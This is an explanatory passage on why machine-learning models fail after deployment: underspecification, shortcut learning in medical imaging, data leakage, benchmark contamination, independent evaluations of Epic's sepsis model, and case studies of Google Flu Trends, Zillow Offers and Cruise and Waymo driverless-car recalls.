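The tumour models that scored alike on familiar slides but very differently on new ones are an example of underspecification, in which many models that do equally well on the test set behave differently in production. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) isolated the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by training the same model repeatedly and changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the model's starting values.

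Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. On the ordinary test the copies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated images. Other changes to the images produced less variation between copies, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points on brightened images. A larger model, first trained on a much bigger collection of photographs, was more accurate throughout, but scores still varied far more between its copies on some altered images than on the ordinary test.

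Many rules for classifying images fit the training data about equally well, and the ordinary test can't separate them because it contains the same kind of images. The random seed determines which rule the model learns. This is consistent with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found, because their models differed widely in accuracy, which made the ordinary test score informative. The 50 copies had almost the same score.

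Extreme pixelation is unlikely in most products, but D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in a model designed for clinics, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random start of the last stage of training, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). AUC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test. The new-camera set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical check suggested that the smaller sample was unlikely to explain all of the extra variation (p = 0.007).

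After a model is retrained, stress-test results from the previous version may not hold for the new one, even if the two have identical standard scores. The developer therefore needs to rerun the stress tests on the version that will ship.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Training more copies and picking the best one doesn't help when the wrong rule earns a higher test score than the right one. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Such a cue is a shortcut, meaning it predicts the right answer in the test data but not in general. Every copy is likely to learn it because it raises the score.

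Signs of which hospital took an X-ray can work in the same way. Two hospitals might supply equal numbers of X-rays, with pneumonia in 30% of patients at the first and 1% at the second. A model that recognised only the hospital, and rated every patient from the first as higher risk, would have an AUC of 0.78 on the pooled images but 0.5 within either hospital.

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, 2018) studied pneumonia models using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. In three of five comparisons, the models did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data. Models could also identify an X-ray's hospital system and department with extremely high accuracy, so the pneumonia models could have used the source of an X-ray as a cue. The lower scores don't prove that they did, because patients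 and machines also differ between hospitals.

Removing a suspected shortcut is more informative. Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a pneumonia model to ignore whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The direction can be a clue to how ill someone is, because staff often use the front-to-back view for patients who can't stand. The altered model did better at outside hospitals than an ordinary one, which suggests that relying on the view had contributed to the ordinary model's errors there.

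Detectors for COVID-19, which researchers built in a hurry, had the same problem. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined which parts of an image influenced a model's answer. They found that recent detectors relied on confounding features instead of signs of disease, and that apparently accurate systems failed at new hospitals. They blame the way researchers had collected the training images. For instance, if the infected patients' X-rays come from one collection and the healthy patients' from another, a model can use any visible difference between the collections to tell the two groups apart. They also warn that external validation isn't sufficient, because a shortcut may also work at the second hospital.

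Developers can look for some shortcuts before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each check a dataset for one known type of shortcut. In the paper's tests, sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative cases in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method can only find shortcuts someone has thought to look for.

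### Leakage in published research

A single input can cause data leakage. One published model for predicting high blood pressure used as an input whether the patient was taking drugs to treat it.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews that found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. In some papers, the training and test data were not properly separated. In others, an input was a proxy for the answer, or the test data came from a different population than the one the paper made claims about. This last category could include cases that other researchers would call distribution shift, such as the X-ray models that Zech studied.

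Kapoor and Narayanan examined research on civil war prediction in detail. From 124 papers, they selected the 12 that predicted civil war, used a separate test set and had published all their code and data. They checked each paper for errors, corrected any they found and reran the analyses. The four papers with errors were the only ones that claimed complex machine-learning models were better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method.

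In one of the four papers, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. If a country's income is missing for a certain year, for example, a program might estimate it from the other columns, including the one that records whether war broke out. The estimate then contains information about the outcome, which a flexible model can learn to use. Two more papers misused a dataset with filled-in values, and the fourth used inputs that were close substitutes for the outcome. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers, and in the other their advantage in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

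Reading the papers alone could not have revealed these errors, according to *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), an earlier version of the study. Nine of the twelve papers also gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One, with only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data, reported an AUC of 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

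By May 2024 the two researchers' running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 affected papers in 30 fields. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they say they suspect this is a vast underestimate, because systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the papers sampled. One review in law, for instance, found problems in 156 of 171 papers. But researchers may be more likely to search where they already suspect a problem. The count also depends on judgement. The 2022 version listed all 62 papers in one radiology review as affected, while the later version lists 16.

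### Test questions that language models have already seen

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, which may include the questions and answers of published tests. Researchers call this benchmark contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that a scan for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, found 13.8% of them contaminated. Philosophy had the highest rate, 66.7%, but each subject had only nine questions, so that is six questions. A different method, which tested whether six models could reconstruct parts of the questions, flagged 72.5% on average. Estimates of contamination evidently depend a great deal on the method.

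The same study rewrote 100 questions so that they referred to their subject indirectly. The six models' accuracy fell by 7.0 points on average and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics, but the figures for law and ethics are imprecise because the 100 questions were spread over six subjects. The models may have memorised the original wording, but the rewritten questions may also have been harder, since an indirect reference adds a step of reasoning.

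Models can be sensitive to wording for reasons other than memorisation. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that they sometimes answer the original question correctly and fail on a paraphrase, but in many other cases they fail on the original and get the paraphrase right, which memorisation can't explain. A stronger test of contamination would apply the same rewording to questions written after the models were trained, and check whether accuracy falls less than on older ones.

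Deleting the test questions from the training data only partly fixes contamination. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions of the questions may remain. Other faults in a test can hide contamination. Researchers using *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit that checks multiple-choice questions with language models, found that models tended to score higher on contaminated questions but lower on questions with two or more writing errors.

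The clearest evidence comes from models that researchers contaminated on purpose, because they know exactly what each model has seen. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports results from 74 copies of Llama 2, a small language model from 2023, each given extra training on one test. Some copies were trained on the actual test questions, some on paraphrases, and a control group only on the practice questions meant for training. The researchers used these copies to calibrate a method that separates score inflation common to all models from inflation that favours some over others, and applied it to 47 publicly released models. Most of the inflation was common to all of them, so scores were too high but the ranking rarely changed.

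Recht and colleagues had found much the same with photographs, for a different reason. In both cases, published scores were more useful for choosing between models than for predicting how often the chosen model would be right, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to release it. The result for language models is less certain to hold for the largest ones, because the deliberately contaminated copies were all small.

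## Independent studies of models already in use

Hospitals record what a model predicted, how staff treated the patient and what happened afterwards. Researchers who did not build the model can use those records to check how well it works in practice. Few other industries let outsiders see such data, so most of the independent evidence comes from medicine. Much of it concerns one product, a sepsis warning from Epic Systems, an American seller of patient-record software.

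### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three people who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment improves the chance of survival, but doctors often can't be sure a patient has sepsis while it is developing. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built a model to warn doctors earlier, using more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Every 15 minutes, the model combines test results, vital signs, medication orders and other entries in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic recommended one between 5 and 8.

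Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Adoption was easy because more than half of American hospitals already kept their records in Epic's software. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but no outsider had checked this. Karandeep Singh, who chaired a committee on machine learning at the University of Michigan's health system, set out to check it.

Singh and his colleagues examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and published the results in 2021. The AUC was 0.63, as University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports. With the alert threshold set at 6, the stays divided as follows:

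| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert in 18% of stays. It flagged 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%) and correctly gave no alert in 83% of the stays without sepsis (its specificity). Only 843 of the 6,971 alerts, about one in eight, were correct.

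So many alerts were false largely because sepsis is uncommon. The share of alerts that are right depends on the sensitivity, the specificity and the share of patients who have the disease, π:

share right = (sensitivity × π) / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

At Michigan, 6.6% of patients had sepsis (π = 0.066), so the share of alerts that were correct was (0.33 × 0.066) / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934), or 12%. If half the patients had had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would have made 66% of alerts correct. If the model had caught every case at Michigan but still raised false alarms for 17% of the patients without sepsis, only 29% of its alerts would have been correct.

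Doctors working without the model's help were better at catching sepsis than the model was. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, yet 60% of those patients still received antibiotics in good time. Only 183 of the 843 patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit ordinary ward staff. It also argued that the product is meant to find patients like the 183, whom staff might otherwise have missed.

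The first argument doesn't explain the low AUC, which takes every threshold into account. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but the model already missed 67% of cases and would have missed more. The second argument is stronger, because even a few earlier treatments could justify some wasted effort. But staff would have had to deal with about 38 alerts for each of those 183 patients and keep taking the alerts seriously.

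### What counts as sepsis

Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from hospitals' billing codes and set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that the model had therefore learned to predict only the cases clinicians noticed, when they noticed them, although clinicians miss some. His team used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

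The choice of sepsis definition can change the result a good deal. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts, applying three established definitions to the same patients and scores. Depending on the definition, the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. A difference in definition could therefore account for part of the gap between Epic's AUC figures and Michigan's, though that gap, at 0.13 to 0.20, was larger than the range found here.

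Results also depend on the hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of the original model in more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Patients with these conditions often have abnormal test results already, which may make sepsis harder to detect.

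How often the model raises alerts varies too. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) used the Michigan team's threshold of 6 in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* and found alerts in 4.9% of 145,885 emergency visits in Texas, compared with 18% of hospital stays in Michigan.

### Predictions made before treatment

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood tests and antibiotics, often before the patient meets any formal definition of sepsis. Those orders go into the record, and the original model used antibiotics as an input. Its score could rise because a doctor was already worried, and the doctor would then learn nothing new from it. This is a form of data leakage, since the orders don't yet exist when a warning would be most useful.

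Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 stays at Michigan. They took the highest score each patient reached before a certain point and moved that point earlier:

| Scores counted | AUC | Cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
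| Until the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. Before the first such order, the model was no better than guessing. Blood cultures made the most difference. Counting only scores from before they were ordered lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, while doing so for fluids lowered it only to 0.61.

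Part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 arose because less information is available about a patient early in a stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that excluded doctors' orders and used only data such as vital signs, age and past visits. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The larger fall in Epic's model suggests that it relied on doctors' suspicions, but early prediction was evidently hard for both models.

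Timing also matters when comparing Epic's model with older methods such as SIRS, a checklist of signs like fever and a fast pulse. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*, the company says its first analysis found that the model identified about 10% more septic patients in time than SIRS did. But an outside study described in TechTarget's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Model Lacks Clinical Decision Support Timeliness* found that, although the model was more accurate at high thresholds, it gave later warnings than SIRS and missed more cases.

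### Epic's revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, trained on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and let each health system tune it to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions in 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had tuned the new model. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own tests of the new version had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the company's figures were a fair guide. The new version's AUC was slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test.

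False alerts remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that share was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital can't simply copy another's setting. The study left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable without one. They made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

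The four health systems were already using the new model's alerts, which may have influenced whom doctors treated and therefore who counted as having sepsis. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem with a shadow run, in which staff never saw the scores. The AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis Epic had used in training. It stayed high when they counted only scores from before antibiotics or blood cultures, but fell to 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate test.

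The mix of patients also raised the overall AUC. In 68% of the encounters that Dutta and colleagues studied, the patient went home from the emergency department. Few of these patients had sepsis, and many were easy for the model to rank below patients who did. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, object to the usual way of calculating these figures. Researchers normally evaluate a model on one score per patient, the highest from the stay or from the period before sepsis began. But staff receive a series of scores and have to decide each time whether sepsis is coming. In 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston, the revised model had an AUC of 0.86 by the usual method. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed the scores hour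 by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and only 4% of alerts were correct.

Those hospitals used a version that Epic had not tuned to their patients, which may partly explain the low figure. Wong and colleagues also found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions of sepsis within 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues' work is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed. Still, both studies found lower accuracy for individual predictions than for whole stays.

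The original version is still in use despite a better replacement. Epic told Wong and colleagues that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations still used the old version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were running the new one.

### Accuracy and the effect on patients

None of these AUCs measures how many patients the model helped or harmed. A poor warning system can do harm by leading to unnecessary antibiotics or distracting staff from sicker patients, but it can also have no effect if staff ignore it.

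The few studies of its effects had conflicting results. Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) reports that the original model made no difference to how soon 226 patients with infections got antibiotics. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a randomised trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, in which patients whose doctors received alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital. The trial also sent alerts to pharmacists, which may have speeded up treatment even where a doctor already suspected sepsis.

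Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts. This larger claimed benefit is less convincing, because the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and a campaign against sepsis can lead staff to diagnose more mild cases. That lowers the death rate even if nobody's treatment improves. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues set out to measure whether the more accurate second version saves lives, so that is still unknown.

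### Eye screening in Thai clinics

An accurate model can also work badly in a clinic. Google developed a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the eye. On stored photographs, its sensitivity and specificity were above 90%, about as good as a specialist's. Thailand had too few specialists to examine everyone with diabetes, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for a result, which the model was expected to give within minutes.

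For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. The researchers worked for Google, so the study was not independent, but they reported the problems they found in detail. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs (21%) because their quality was too low.

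Google had set a strict standard for image quality to reduce the risk of a wrong diagnosis. The system rejected images with some blur or a dark area even when it could have made a confident prediction. Good photographs need a dark room, where the pupils widen, but only two of the clinics had a dedicated room that staff could darken. Nurses also had many patients to photograph and little time to retake pictures. Patients whose photographs were rejected were told to see a specialist, which could mean travelling to another hospital on another day. Slow internet connections caused further delays. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and staff screened 100 patients instead of the expected 200.

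Sensitivity and specificity calculated from usable photographs reflect none of this. A clinic also needs to know how many patients will leave with a result, and the developer can find out only by trying the system in the clinic's own rooms, with its cameras and staff.

A larger trial of the model in the same national screening programme followed 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*). The model caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the specialists who checked the images, and had about the same specificity. But staff referred 31.5% of patients to a specialist, for reasons that included unreadable photographs and poor eyesight as well as signs of disease.

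### How often models do worse than expected

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu and colleagues, 2022) is a systematic review of 83 studies, published between 2015 and early 2021, that tested models on medical images from outside their original source. Of the 86 models in these studies, 70 (81%) did worse on the outside images. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 models and by at least 0.10 for 21.

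If moving to a new hospital made no difference on average, about half of the models would do worse by chance. The observed 81% is well above half, but it includes many small falls. The 24% share that lost at least 0.10 is a better guide to how often a developer should expect a serious problem. Most of these were research models, though, and their developers may have been less willing to publish an external test that went badly. Some of the losses may come from models relying on shortcuts, such as signs in a chest X-ray of which hospital took it.

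According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, combined 22 outside studies of five Epic models that hospitals were using, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The average AUC for every model was lower than Epic's figure, and for three models it was below Epic's stated range of uncertainty. The sepsis model averaged 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models, and pointed to the better results that Wong and colleagues found for a revised version.

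Such reviews can include only models that outsiders were able to test, which excludes products whose makers or users don't share any data. The tests also require hospitals with enough staff to run them. These are often large teaching hospitals, which treat sicker patients. Epic's original model did worse with such patients, so its published results may understate how well it works at a small community hospital.

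A model that works well at first may also get worse with age. Vela and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, trained four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets from health-care operations, transport, finance and weather. They then tested the models on progressively later data without retraining them. Quality declined over time in 91% of the 128 combinations. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly.

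These experiments used historical records, not products in use, and the 91% does not measure the size of the declines. Many developers also retrain their models regularly. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in Epic's revised model over almost six months, although that is a short time to look for one.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6%) had been recalled, 182 times in total. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that many of the faults were already present on release.

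That 43% is partly a result of when Lee and colleagues looked, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. A recall can also mean a software update rather than withdrawal from the market, and the fault may be in a part of the device unrelated to machine learning. A device that has not been recalled may still work badly. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their products may have had more faults, or more users to notice them.

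## Case reports: forecasts, house prices and driverless cars

Counts of recalled devices don't show what the developers had tested or what they concluded from the tests. The records of Google's flu estimates, Zillow's house purchases and two companies' driverless cars are fuller, so we can trace how a fault got past the tests, who noticed it and how long it lasted.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began using people's searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, already published such figures, but about two weeks late. Google wanted to provide them without the delay.

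Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 CDC data points on flu and built a model from 45 terms that fitted well. They then tested the model on data they had held back from the winter of 2007–08. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, point out that searching 50 million terms for matches to 1,152 data points was very likely to find terms that matched the CDC's figures but had nothing to do with flu. If the points had been independent, the best of 50 million meaningless terms would have reached a correlation of less than 0.2, so chance alone would not have produced a close match. But the points covered only a few winters, and anything that peaks in winter will fit them well. Searches about high-school basketball did, and the engineers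 removed them by hand. Testing on one more winter couldn't show which of the remaining terms followed flu and which followed the season.

In 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1, spread outside the usual season, and Google's flu model missed it completely. Google revised the model that year and then left it almost unchanged until October 2013. From August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season, and by early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's figures.

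The usual explanation for the overestimates was that alarming news reports had led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues accept that this may have contributed in the winter of 2012–13, but it can't explain two years of overestimates. They think changes to Google's own search engine are a likelier cause. In June 2011 Google began suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 it began offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could increase searches about flu without any increase in illness, which would be concept shift. The evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published its 45 terms and outsiders couldn't rerun the model.

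The overestimates had lasted about 18 months when the journal *Nature* drew attention to them in February 2013. Google could have found them much sooner by comparing its estimates with the CDC's figures as they came out. One week's error helped to predict the next week's, so Google could have used past errors to correct its new estimates.

Google's original test also did not compare the model with a simple method. A projection from old CDC figures and the time of year was off by 0.31 percentage points on average, against 0.49 for Google's estimates. Combining the two, and correcting for Google's recent errors, reduced the average error to 0.23. The searches therefore contained useful information that the official figures lacked, but Google had published its estimates without combining them with those figures. The October 2013 changes do not seem to have solved the problem, since Lazer and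 colleagues called their study of the following season *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 to renovate and resell. It planned to earn a small margin on each sale rather than bet on rising prices. According to the shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire, this plan depended on forecasting house prices accurately three to six months ahead. On a call with investors, Zillow Group (2021) said it had tested the idea on historical data and in simulations. It had publicly committed to staying within two percentage points of breaking even.

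Zillow made 5.76% on its houses in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. When it closed Zillow Offers, its house-buying business, it hoped to sell 7,000 houses for $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). Its target was to stay within 2% of breaking even, which at that price allowed a gain or loss of up to $8,000 per house. Instead, it went from a gain of about $23,000 to an expected loss of $20,000 to $28,000.

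In October 2021 Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy homes, and blamed a backlog of renovations. About two weeks later it announced that it was closing its home-buying business because house prices were too hard to forecast. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow had lost about $304 million in the third quarter and would cut a quarter of its more than 6,400 staff. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* also cites the amount of capital the business required.

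Zillow blamed an extraordinary market, in which a pandemic had briefly frozen sales and then pushed prices up at a record rate. The market was unusual, but Zillow had already seen both events by the middle of 2021, and it admitted that its forecasts had been wrong in both directions. The gain of 5.76% was a warning because it was almost three times as large as the target allowed. The forecasts had already failed, though in a way that made money.

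Zillow's management decided how many houses to buy. The company bought 9,680 in the third quarter and sold 3,032. Reselling a house took months, so Zillow could buy thousands more before it learned how accurate its recent forecasts had been, and it couldn't return the houses when the forecasts were wrong. Some critics also accused managers of raising offers above the model's figures to persuade more owners to sell. Zillow has not published the original forecasts and offers for each house, which would be needed to work out how much of the loss came from the model and how much from the managers.

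### How buying on estimates selects the overvalued houses

A company that buys houses based on a model's estimates can lose money even if those estimates are right on average. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so the company buys a disproportionate share of the houses its model overvalued.

Suppose the model estimates a house's resale value, V, with an error e that averages zero across all houses and has a standard deviation of σ. The company offers $20,000 less than the estimate to leave room for profit. Owners know what their houses are worth, and will give up $20,000 for a quick and certain sale. An owner accepts if

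V + e − 20,000 ≥ V − 20,000

which is true whenever e ≥ 0. The company therefore buys only the houses it has overvalued. If the errors are normally distributed, the average error among those houses is

E[e | e ≥ 0] = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

With σ at $20,000, the company overvalues the houses it buys by $16,000 on average, so it makes $4,000 on each instead of the planned $20,000. If the market becomes less predictable and σ rises to $30,000, the average overvaluation rises to $24,000. The company then loses $4,000 per house, even though the model's average error across all houses is still zero.

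Testing the model on past sales would miss this, because those sales include houses whose owners would have refused the company's offer. The company has to measure the error on the houses it buys. In practice owners are less sure what their houses are worth, which weakens the effect. Competition strengthens it, because when several companies bid, the one that overestimates the house's value the most tends to win. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it resembles the earlier problem of picking the best of 20 equally good models by their test scores.

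Selection explains why larger errors would be costly even if they cancelled out on average. It can't explain Zillow's losses by itself, because owners were also free to refuse its offers in the quarter when it made money. Zillow also had three years of purchases it could have used to estimate the effect before it bought 9,680 houses in a single quarter.

### Cruise's collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over as programmed, dragging the woman about 20 feet and seriously injuring her.

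Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision because it clears the road, but it was dangerous here because the pedestrian was under the car. A test of whether the car pulls over safely after a collision would not reveal this fault unless it included a case where the car should stay still.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It also accused the company of not disclosing the dragging at first, which Cruise disputed. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and changed the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after such a collision. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, Cruise lost its permits to deploy driverless cars and to test them without a human operator. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

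### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's reported rate of injury-causing crashes is well below that of human drivers, but an average over all driving can hide a fault in one situation. Several such faults have led to recalls. Waymo owns its cars, so a recall is usually a public filing about a software change that may already be complete. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 vehicles that could run into gates and chains, but according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, Waymo had updated all of them by December 2024. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025) reports that the company knew of 16 such collisions between 2022 and late 2024, none of which caused injuries.

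The next recall followed a software regression, which Waymo describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had features to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A version dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted the behaviour of other road users. After this change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

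Waymo released this version broadly in mid-September. Its monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, but its engineers identified the fault only in October, while investigating an increase in such events. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, prompted by media reports. Waymo updated the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and decided on 2 December to file a recall for 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

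The school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 violations. In one, according to a district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025), a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. The letter said that five violations came after Waymo wrote to reassure the district on 5 November, according to School Bus Fleet. Some of those cars may not yet have had the update, which took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet.

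*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, describes a case on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. Its software then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, so Waymo's failure was hardly unusual on that road. But an offline test of the software could not have detected the assistant's mistake, because the system in use included a person.

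In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents had occurred after Waymo said every car had the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements can be true if later changes solved a problem the first fix had not.

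### Floods and closed freeways

Waymo's next two recalls concerned software that had been in use for much longer. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down but still drove into it. The same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places where its cars might meet a flooded high-speed road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles, with production dates going back to March 2022. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

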